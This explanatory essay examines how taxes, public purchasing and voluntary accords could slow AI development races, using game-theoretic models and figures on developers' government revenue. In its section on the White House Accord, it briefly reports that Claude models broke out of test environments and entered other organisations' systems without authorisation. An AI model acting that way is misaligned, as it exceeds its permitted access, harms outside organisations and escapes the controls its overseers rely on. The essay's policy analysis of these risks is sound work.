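# Public procurement and taxation as tools for steering AI quality and slowing races between developers

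## What governments could change by buying and taxing AI

Public procurement is the purchase of goods and services by public bodies under set rules. Procurement and taxation let a government influence what companies make without banning anything. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri recommend that governments use both to influence artificial intelligence (AI). They first made the case in 2018, and a journal published the full version in 2019.

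The two economists were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at every kind of problem. They expected whichever company or government laboratory built one first to gain a world-dominating technology. They feared that a prize of that size would set off a race whose winner had skimped on safety. A tax would shrink the prize. Taxing and public buying together would also raise the amount of research a team has to pay for before it can compete, and would give rivals a reason to cooperate. The economists wanted few competitors because they thought AGI would be harder to control if more teams were trying to build it.

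The buying proposals involve very large customers, such as the European Union and US government agencies. Such a customer could push developers to coordinate and be open about their work. It could also help pay the research costs of a safe AGI, add to public knowledge of AI and spread access to AI tools. Some of the tax and buying proposals could work against each other, because a tax makes AI development less rewarding while public research money makes it cheaper. Whether their combined effect is a safer outcome depends on exactly what a government taxes and buys.

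### Why developers go faster than they would like

In an AI race, developers gain by reaching a capability before their rivals, which gives them a reason to spend less on safety or to go faster. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" (those with the most capable models), according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Baasch added that one lab's model overtakes another's on some test every week, and called this a blessing. It probably is for customers, but Baasch was talking about antitrust law, which deals with companies that face too little competition. The worry about a race is that the risks a developer takes can also affect people outside the company.

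Suppose an accident at any one of three equal labs would ruin all three. A lab that speeds up makes an accident more likely, but it keeps the whole head start and bears only a third of the industry's losses if an accident happens. So it will accept more risk than the three labs would if they decided together, and even more than the public would, since an accident could also hurt people outside the industry. Economists call harm that falls on others in this way an externality.

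An example with invented numbers shows why good intentions don't fix this. Two equally skilled developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. The loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe would wipe out the prize.

- If both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and each can expect 45.
- If both hurry, the odds are still even but the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, so each can expect 35.
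- If only one hurries, it wins four times in five. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, so the one that hurries can expect 64 and the other 16.

| | B goes slowly | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A hurries** | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

A gains 19 by hurrying whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both hurry and get 35 without either making a mistake, though both would prefer 45. A promise doesn't help much, because a developer that fully trusts its rival to go slowly still gains 19 by breaking its own word. A limit that binds every developer in the race would help.

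The economist Li Gan (2026) works through a larger version with three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making models more capable. In the model, racing labs use half, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule set in their joint interest, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

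Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then tuned the model so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The figures are therefore not forecasts. The more useful result is what happens when one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule. Its two rivals cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves.

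Gan also separates the effect of the shared risk from that of the wish to beat a rival to the prize. The split depends on which of the two is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75 percent. If that risk is 25 percent, the prize accounts for 44 percent. A tax or other measure that only shrinks the prize would therefore leave a good part of the problem in place, and that part is larger the less dangerous one thinks AI is.

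### What a corrective tax does

A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, makes a firm bear a cost it imposes on others. In the two-developer example, a charge of 20 on hurrying is enough to remove the incentive to hurry. Depending on what the other developer does, A would then get 44 from hurrying and 45 from going slowly, or 15 from hurrying and 16 from going slowly. Both developers therefore go slowly, and neither pays the tax.

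Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to fund the public bodies that oversee it. A tax that stopped the harmful activity completely would raise no money for the other two purposes. Most taxes discourage an activity only in part, so a government can expect some progress on all three, but it still has to decide which it wants most.

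Two laws both called an "AI tax" could therefore have quite different effects on a race, depending on the tax base, which is what the government taxes. If the government took half of the winner's prize and put no charge on hurrying, every figure in the table would halve, and A would still do better by hurrying, 32 against 22.5. In this example, a tax on the prize discourages hurrying only if hurrying also costs money and the developer cannot deduct that cost from its taxable income.

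Faivre and Cen use data centres to make a similar point about tax bases. The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect their electricity bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities also build for demand that may never arrive, and regulators can let them recover the cost from other customers. A tax on the electricity AI companies use would push them towards more efficient training, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would push them towards steadier, more predictable demand. Neither tax would necessarily reduce the number of data centres.

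Utilities already meter electricity, but separating out the share that serves AI is much harder, since running a search engine, for instance, also produces data that companies use to train models. A company can also escape a local tax by doing its computing somewhere else, an effect known as leakage. Virginia's lawmakers have approved one such tax, on data centres' electricity. Such taxes are a response to pressure on power grids and household bills, and any effect on a race between developers would be a by-product.

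### Better systems and slower development

AI quality means how safe, reliable and fair a system is and how much control its users have over it, as distinct from how capable it is. Speed means how quickly developers reach new capabilities. Policy debates often conflate quality and speed, as Naudé and Dimitri do when they prescribe the same two measures for a hasty race and a badly made system. But a measure that improves quality can also make the race faster.

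Suppose new safety requirements halve the chance of catastrophe in every square of the table. If both developers hurry, the chance falls from 30 percent to 15. But hurrying also becomes more attractive. A developer with a slow rival can now expect 72 from hurrying and 47.5 from going slowly, so hurrying gains it 24.5 instead of the previous 19.

The same thing happens in Gan's model. When every lab must use 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from their customers. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

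In Gan's model, slowing down makes AI safer only because safety research continues in the meantime, so developers know more about how to control each level of capability when they reach it. Without that learning, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. A government that taxes speed therefore has some reason to care about what developers do with the extra time.

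A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a public contract. It gives the supplier a reason to improve the quality of its product, and other customers benefit if the supplier sells them the same model. It affects the speed of development only as a side effect, for example when required tests delay a release.

Procurement of innovation, in which a public body pays to develop something not yet on the market or becomes its first buyer, also affects quality by funding safety work that no private customer has ordered. But it could make a race worse if the contract goes to whoever is ahead, because that adds to the prize. In the example, if the prize rises from 100 to 120, the gain from hurrying rises from 19 to almost 23.

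A corrective tax on compute used for capability research slows development by making each advance more expensive. It does not directly improve quality unless the government spends the revenue on inspectors and testing.

A public buyer could in principle slow AI developers by making publication of their research a condition of payment. Naudé and Dimitri hoped that public buyers would spread knowledge of AI. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead of the others and each one's research adds to a danger that it shares in full. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. A contract seems unlikely to bring about anything close to the full, immediate publication in the model.

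### The White House Accord

The US government's main response to the safety failures of 2026 is an accord with AI companies that relies on neither a purchasing rule nor a tax. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "AI"). The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first five develop leading models, and Nvidia mainly makes the chips they run on. All six are American, so the accord does not cover developers in China or any other country.

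The text takes up a single page, with the signatures on another. Under it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into other systems;
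- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The clause about breaking into other systems followed recent incidents in AI testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

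The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They left legislation for later, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and companies do not have to publish their audit results. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

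Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". Anthropic's own position is close to that of developer A, since it faces both the prize and the shared risk. In a leaked prospectus for investors, which Basu describes from a Reuters report, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

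Using the three-lab model, Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company set its own pace. Audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, within the limits that the 25 percent case suggests. This assessment may be a bit too pessimistic, because the three-lab model does not represent oversight itself. A board committee that held back an AI model until engineers had fixed a fault would slow that company down, at least for a while. But the accord doesn't require a committee to do this, and a rival that didn't wait would gain.

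Outside reactions focused mostly on enforcement. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londono of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

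The companies could not easily go further alone, because a private agreement among competitors to hold back research would raise antitrust questions. Gan points out that even the planned meetings on safety standards may do so. A public buyer has more freedom to influence quality. An agency could ask to see the external auditor's findings before signing a contract, and a company that had neglected its audits would risk losing the sale.

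## Work out what payments and taxes do to competing developers

A payment or a tax can change how much developers spend on a race, how careful they are, and which of them stay in it. Two early models cover different parts of this. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competing teams choose how careful to be but not how much to spend. Naudé and Dimitri built on that work to reach their advice about taxing and buying AI, but in their model teams choose their spending instead of their level of care. So neither model alone can show whether a tax makes AI safer.

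### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing.

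Two numbers describe the race. The first is the importance of capability, μ. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so the largest possible lead in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution if μ is 1, and twice as much if μ is 2. The second is enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI works. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

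The model's predictions are Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that slightly lowers its safety wins slightly more often. But it also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. The gain and loss balance when safety equals μ/(e·n), or total safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

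Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At an enmity of 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
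| **5 teams, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

At either value of μ, the race is more dangerous with five teams than with two. The danger falls when capability matters more, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think governments can do little about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

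Less intuitively, information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to cut its own precautions until the runner-up would no longer gain by taking fewer. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a race between two closely matched teams is almost certain to end in disaster.

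That is a problem for Naudé and Dimitri's hope that public buyers would make developers more open. But the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once and can't react to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other over time, and find that seeing immediately when a rival stops helps both firms stop. So a public buyer should probably care more about whether developers disclose that they have slowed down than whether they disclose how good their best model is.

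More teams are safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and the race is already fairly safe. With only that knowledge, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, the risk is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two. At the same enmity but a μ of 1, the risk is 72 percent with five teams and 56 percent with two. Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge.

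Money can't buy capability in this model, but a government can still change what winning and losing are worth. At an enmity of 1, a tax on the winner has no effect on safety, because it reduces the value of winning and what a team loses by ruining its own project by the same proportion. The same thing happened in the previous section's two-developer example when the government took half of the prize. A tax does improve safety if the teams would benefit somewhat from a rival's success, because it narrows the gap between winning and losing.

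A payment to the loser narrows that gap even at an enmity of 1. Suppose a successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a government promises to pay the losing team 0.2 whenever the winner's AI works. If there are two teams, μ is 1, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the promise lowers the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 37.5 percent.

### A race in which teams choose how much to spend

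Naudé and Dimitri use a contest model, a game in which every competitor pays for its effort and the chance of winning rises with that effort. The prize is an AGI that dominates all earlier AI, and it counts as 1. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team's chance of winning is

a·x / (b + x + y)

Here a is the best chance the team could have, given its technology and knowledge. The number b measures how hard the research is for that team. Without a rival, the team would have to invest b to reach half of its best chance. Each unit of investment costs c. The two teams' chances can add up to less than 1, so both may fail to build an AGI.

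Naudé and Dimitri assume that a team wants the highest possible chance of winning and cares about money only to the extent that it can't expect to make a loss. More investment always raises its chance, so it keeps investing until the expected winnings only just cover the cost. That happens when a·x/(b + x + y) equals c·x, which simplifies to

x + y = a/c − b

The team's competition coefficient, a/c − b, is the largest total investment, including the rival's, at which the team still breaks even.

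This is why only the strongest team invests. Suppose one team has a coefficient of 6 and its rival has one of 5.5. When total investment reaches 5.5, the weaker team can't invest more without expecting a loss, but the stronger team can. As the stronger team invests more, the weaker team has to cut back to avoid a loss, until it leaves the race and the stronger team invests 6 alone. If both coefficients are 6, the teams can split the investment of 6 between them in any way.

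Naudé and Dimitri took some comfort from this. They reasoned that AGI is hard to build, so few teams will be strong enough to compete, and controlling AGI may be easier than Armstrong and colleagues feared.

### A tax on the prize and a second prize

A team with a = 0.4, c = 0.05 and b = 2 has an a/c of 8, so its coefficient is 6 and it invests 6. Its chance of success is 0.4 × 6/8, or 30 percent. It expects to win 0.3 and spends 0.3, so it breaks even on average.

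A tax at rate t on the prize changes the coefficient to (1 − t)·a/c − b. A 50 percent tax halves the first term to 4, and the team invests 2. Its investment falls by two-thirds although the tax takes only half of the prize, because the research is as hard as before. Its chance of success falls by less, from 30 to 20 percent, because the first units of investment raise it the most. At 75 percent or more, the team invests nothing. This assumes that the team can't deduct its research costs from the taxed amount.

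A second prize is a reward for a useful result that falls short of winning the race. Naudé and Dimitri suggest that a government could offer one through procurement of innovation, by paying for AI that is advanced but not dominant. Suppose the second prize is worth 0.2 and the team's best possible chance of ending up with it, d, is 0.5. That adds 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, to the 0.4 in the break-even calculation. The coefficient becomes 0.5/0.05 − 2, so the team invests 8, and its chance of building the dominant AGI rises to 0.4 × 8/10, or 32 percent. (The formula in the published paper would give 40 percent, because it counts the value of the second prize as if it were part of the chance of winning the main one.)

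The two recommended tools therefore pull in opposite directions on speed. A government that used both would get these results:

| Second prize | Tax on the main prize | Investment | Chance of the dominant AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 | 30% |
| None | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| None | 75% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | None | 8 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 4 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 2 | 20% |

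A 25 percent tax exactly cancels the second prize. With the second prize on offer, a 75 percent tax no longer ends the research, and only a 100 percent tax would.

Naudé and Dimitri knew that a second prize makes AGI more likely, and wrote that this makes public control more urgent. They still wanted one because it would raise the amount a team has to invest to compete, which they expected to keep weaker teams out and improve the quality of the research. But a tax lowers that amount. In the example, a rival needs a coefficient above 6 to displace the leader when there is no tax or second prize, but only above 2 with a 50 percent tax. Naudé and Dimitri say that their measures would shrink the prize and also raise the research needed to compete, but the first effect comes from the tax and the other from the second prize, and each tool partly undoes the other's effect.

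The paper also recommends changing patent law. If the owner of the first AGI can patent any inventions it makes, winning the race becomes worth more, which works like a negative tax in the model.

### A tax can change which team leads

A tax on the prize weakens some teams more than others. The team in the example is the high-potential team, with an a/c of 8 and a b of 2. Its rival is a fast-starting team, with an a/c of only 6 but a b of 0.5, so it gets close to its best chance with much less investment. Without a tax, their coefficients are 6 and 5.5, and the fast-starting team stays out.

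A 50 percent tax halves a/c for both teams and does not change b. The coefficients become 2 for the high-potential team and 2.5 for the fast-starting team, so the fast-starting team invests and the high-potential team leaves. The teams switch positions once the tax rises above 25 percent.

This also makes the tax less effective than it looks. Suppose both teams pay 0.05 for a unit of investment. A government that had studied only the original leader would expect a 50 percent tax to cut the chance of AGI to 20 percent, but with the fast-starting team in the lead the chance is 25 percent. The government would also expect a 75 percent tax to end all research, when it would actually take about 92 percent. The new leader would not necessarily build a safer AGI, since it might need little money either because it has better methods or because it skips expensive tests.

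Naudé and Dimitri treat the tax as if there were only one government. They accept that countries would eventually have to coordinate, but think this isn't urgent because only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. The example suggests that it is urgent, because if the fast-starting team were in another country and paid no tax, any tax above 6.25 percent on the high-potential team would put the fast-starting team ahead.

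### Whether less research means better AI

Naudé and Dimitri want to prevent a rushed and unsafe AGI, but the teams in their model choose only how much to invest. In the model, a tax makes AGI of any kind less likely. Naudé and Dimitri assume, but do not show, that the tax would also lead to a better AGI.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all AGIs built in a hurry would be disastrous. Without a tax, the team in the example has a 30 percent chance of building one, so the risk of disaster is 15 percent. The 50 percent tax cuts the chance of AGI to 20 percent and the risk to 10 percent, though any AGI the team does build is just as likely to be disastrous. But if the team saves money by dismissing its safety staff first, so that three-quarters of such AGIs would be disastrous, the risk is back at 15 percent.

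Real developers make this choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make AI's risks worse, and argues that investing in prevention is no longer enough. Companies also have to improve their models more slowly, in Amodei's view, so that prevention can keep up.

Naudé and Dimitri could best defend their argument by borrowing its missing step from Armstrong and colleagues, who show that fewer teams are usually safer because each has less reason to cut corners. This helps only if a policy reduces the number of teams, and Naudé and Dimitri's model usually has only one to begin with. A tax makes that team invest less, replaces it with another or ends the research, and none of these outcomes reduces a race from five teams to two. If several equal teams face the same tax, they stay equal and can all remain in the race.

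Their paper contains a more direct answer, a tax whose rate falls as the quality of the AGI rises. If the government could measure that quality, this tax would give a team a reason to care about safety, which the simple tax on the prize does not.

The model's prediction that a team that falls behind will leave the race is also doubtful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but the player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

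In exploratory analyses of a game, players who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. Players were also more likely to choose it after their opponent had. The game differs from a real race, where the risk would also fall on other people. Still, a tax that pushes a developer into second place might make it more reckless rather than remove it from the race.

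### Why several developers are racing anyway

The prediction that one team will invest alone looks wrong today, since the White House official in the previous section counted at least five frontier labs. Naudé and Dimitri did expect about half a dozen serious contenders, but in their equations only one team invests unless teams tie. They supported their expectation with machine learning patent applications, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated in the United States. Of those three companies, only Google is among the leading developers that signed the White House Accord.

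The simplest explanation is a tie between coefficients. Labs that hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips might have nearly equal coefficients. But in the model the tie must be exact, since a team with a coefficient of 5.9 still drops out against one with 6. This may be more a fault of the mathematics than of the idea, because no lab could measure its coefficient that precisely.

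Motives explain this better. Naudé and Dimitri also consider a leading team that wants the largest expected profit instead of the best chance of winning. Such a team stops investing when one more unit would cost more than it brings in, well before it has spent all its expected winnings. If the high-potential team had this motive and no rival, it would invest only 2 units instead of 6.

In this example, the restraint of profit-seeking companies mostly makes room for a more determined rival, even though a government might feel safer with such companies in front. If the fast-starting team is still willing to spend all it can to win, it enters and invests about 5.0, and the high-potential team cuts back to about 0.5. Both are then in the race, but the weaker, fast-starting team does almost all the research.

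The model also allows for two equal teams that both want profit, though the paper doesn't work through this case. With the numbers in the main example, each team invests about 1.7, for a total of about 3.5. A 50 percent tax cuts the total to about 1.2, and a 75 percent tax cuts it to zero, as before. The second prize raises the total to about 4.5. So the conclusion that taxes reduce investment and second prizes increase it doesn't depend on teams caring only about winning.

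A lab that never builds an AGI can still sell a useful product, which acts as a second prize. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a second prize makes the strongest team invest more, but that team still invests alone. They write in their conclusion that a second prize brings in more competitors, which their equations don't show. Commercial products may help explain why developers spend so much, but in this model they can't explain why there are several of them.

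### How the number of firms changes the effect

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a choice that Naudé and Dimitri left out, which is how each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays its AGI.

If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This supports Armstrong and colleagues on the effect of adding teams. It differs from Naudé and Dimitri's model, which leaves out safety and in which dividing investment among tied teams doesn't change the total.

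Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Beyond that level, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why a firm might sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone.

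The critical number also determines what a tax or a payment does. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. But when there are few firms it also makes the AGI safer, and when there are many it makes the AGI more dangerous. Taking resources away does the reverse:

| | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm has less to spend** | AGI comes later and is more dangerous | AGI comes later and is safer |
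| **Each firm has more to spend** | AGI comes sooner and is safer | AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous |

So a tax that reduces developers' budgets is clearly useful only when many firms are competing. When there are few, the government has to weigh the extra time a tax provides against a more dangerous result. A payment has the opposite effects. Dziuda says that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the rest, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Naudé and Dimitri also wanted a few well-funded teams, but they expected a tax to help produce them.

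A government would struggle to know which column it is in. Five frontier labs could be above or below the critical number, which depends on what firms expect to gain from AGI and how dangerous they think it is. Firms have reasons to misstate both. Warnings from executives don't settle the question, since a firm might see a serious risk of catastrophe and still expect to gain on average.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition may lead firms to release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. A tax on early release would make sense in the first case but worsen the delay in the second.

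Two of the measures that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study depend less on getting a tax rate right. One lets a firm commit to going slowly. If rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and every firm can end up better off.

The other is a publicly supported AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to a UChicago Harris article, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and make private competitors more cautious. But it would also add a competitor, which normally makes a race worse in this model, so the benefit depends on the project staying cautious when it falls behind.

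## Judge whether government purchasing can change what developers make

A payment changes a race between developers only if it is large enough to matter to them. Public purchases make up roughly an eighth of the economy in rich countries, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But governments account for a much smaller share of sales at the companies that build frontier AI, so an agency's own spending is usually not enough to change their products.

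### How much of a developer's revenue comes from government

The government's share of a developer's revenue is what public bodies pay the developer in a year divided by its total revenue that year. This is easiest to calculate for Anthropic, because a lawsuit and a stock market listing have made many of its figures public.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. The agreement, at most $100 million a year, would be about 0.15 percent of that annual revenue.

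Other agencies also buy Anthropic's Claude models, some of them through contractors. In March 2026, Anthropic executives told the courts they expected more than $150 million in annual revenue from Defense Department contracts and more than $500 million from the whole public sector, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

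Anthropic was much smaller at the time. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. The government's share depends heavily on which of these totals one uses:

| Public business per year | Share of $9 billion (end of 2025) | Share of $47 billion (May 2026) | Share of $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
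|---|---|---|---|
| **Pentagon agreement at its ceiling, $100 million** | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| **Expected Defense Department revenue, $150 million** | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| **Expected public-sector revenue, $500 million** | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The 2025 column slightly overstates the public sector's share because it compares a forecast for 2026 with the previous year's sales. The last column may understate the share, because Futurum Group notes that Anthropic's accounting inflates its revenue relative to companies that report net figures, which exclude the part of the price that a reseller keeps. If resellers kept a third of Anthropic's reported revenue, the share would be 1.1 percent instead of 0.7.

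Google, OpenAI and xAI each have a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the full amount would equal about 0.06 percent of its 2024 revenue of $350 billion.

Because these shares are so small, a developer has little reason to accept a condition that costs it much private business. Suppose every dollar of Anthropic's revenue is equally profitable, and an agency asks for a change to the model that all customers use. With $500 million from public buyers and $67.5 billion from everyone else, the change stops being worthwhile once it drives away 0.74 percent of the other business. A change that made the model refuse more requests could easily drive away that much, but one that private customers also wanted would not.

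### Products sold for almost nothing

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, began announcing AI deals at nominal prices. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government. Google then asked for 47 cents per agency and xAI for 42 cents.

Buyers usually apply pressure by threatening to spend their money elsewhere, but an agency that pays $1 for a service has almost no money to withhold. If it asked for something expensive, the developer could withdraw the offer and save the cost of running the service. A $1 sale also wouldn't work as a second prize in Naudé and Dimitri's sense, because it is worth almost nothing.

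But developers presumably sell so cheaply because they hope that staff will get used to the product and that agencies will later pay full price. Anthropic's executives told the courts that they expected public-sector business to grow to multiple billions of dollars over five years. An agency can still threaten to withhold that future business, but the threat works only if the developer believes the agency would switch.

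That threat becomes less believable once staff have built their work around one company's model. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari find in *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that some state AI contracts run for a decade or more. An agency is therefore more likely to get safety conditions before it accepts a cheap trial than after the trial ends.

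Competition between developers also helps an agency get what it asks for, whether or not that makes the system safer. When Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, asked Anthropic for fewer limits on AI in February 2026, he told the company that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised Anthropic's concerns.

### How a small buyer can have a large effect

A condition set by a government agency reaches a developer's other customers only when changing the main product costs less than making a separate one for the government. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models that Anthropic made for national security work, while other customers have kept the existing product. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The safeguard on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic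 can't see.

Private buyers may also copy a public standard to avoid writing their own. FedRAMP, the federal certification scheme for cloud services, lets many agencies rely on the same security review, and a private company can treat the certificate as free evidence that a service is secure. Claude received authorisation at the scheme's highest level in June 2025. But cloud companies often meet government requirements in separate data centres for government customers, so other customers benefit less, as with Claude Gov.

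A government's opinion of a supplier can affect the supplier's other sales. The Standard reports that after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in early 2026, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million were in trouble, and that sum was more than the Defense Department revenue Anthropic expected to lose. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract.

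The executives who gave these figures were asking a court for urgent help, so they had reason to stress the damage. On 5 March, Amodei had assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The two accounts could both be true if the harm came mostly from customers who interpreted the government's threats more broadly than the law allowed. Anthropic's revenue still grew about fivefold between December and May, but a court suspended much of the blacklisting in late March, so this growth doesn't show that a blacklisting is harmless.

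States and cities have less to spend. Kim and Kesari put the median state AI contract at about $1 million, which Anthropic earns in roughly eight minutes. But states and cities can pool their spending through cooperative purchases, in which one state invites bids and negotiates a contract that other states and cities can then use. A shared contract could spread a condition, good or bad, to many such buyers at once.

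States currently seem to use little of this power. Kim and Kesari analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 percent of the provisions were boilerplate. Only 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability.

Large contractors can extend a government's reach much further. Pentagon contractors must often pass their contract terms on to subcontractors, including software suppliers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the blacklisting could cost the company between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon. He put the possible loss across the whole business at multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 13 times the direct Defense Department revenue at stake.

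### What purchasing conditions changed in other markets

Some of the best evidence on whether private buyers follow a public one comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green with similar cities that had no such rule. The rules did not apply to private builders. Simcoe and Toffel looked at how many private projects in each group of cities used LEED, a voluntary standard for green buildings.

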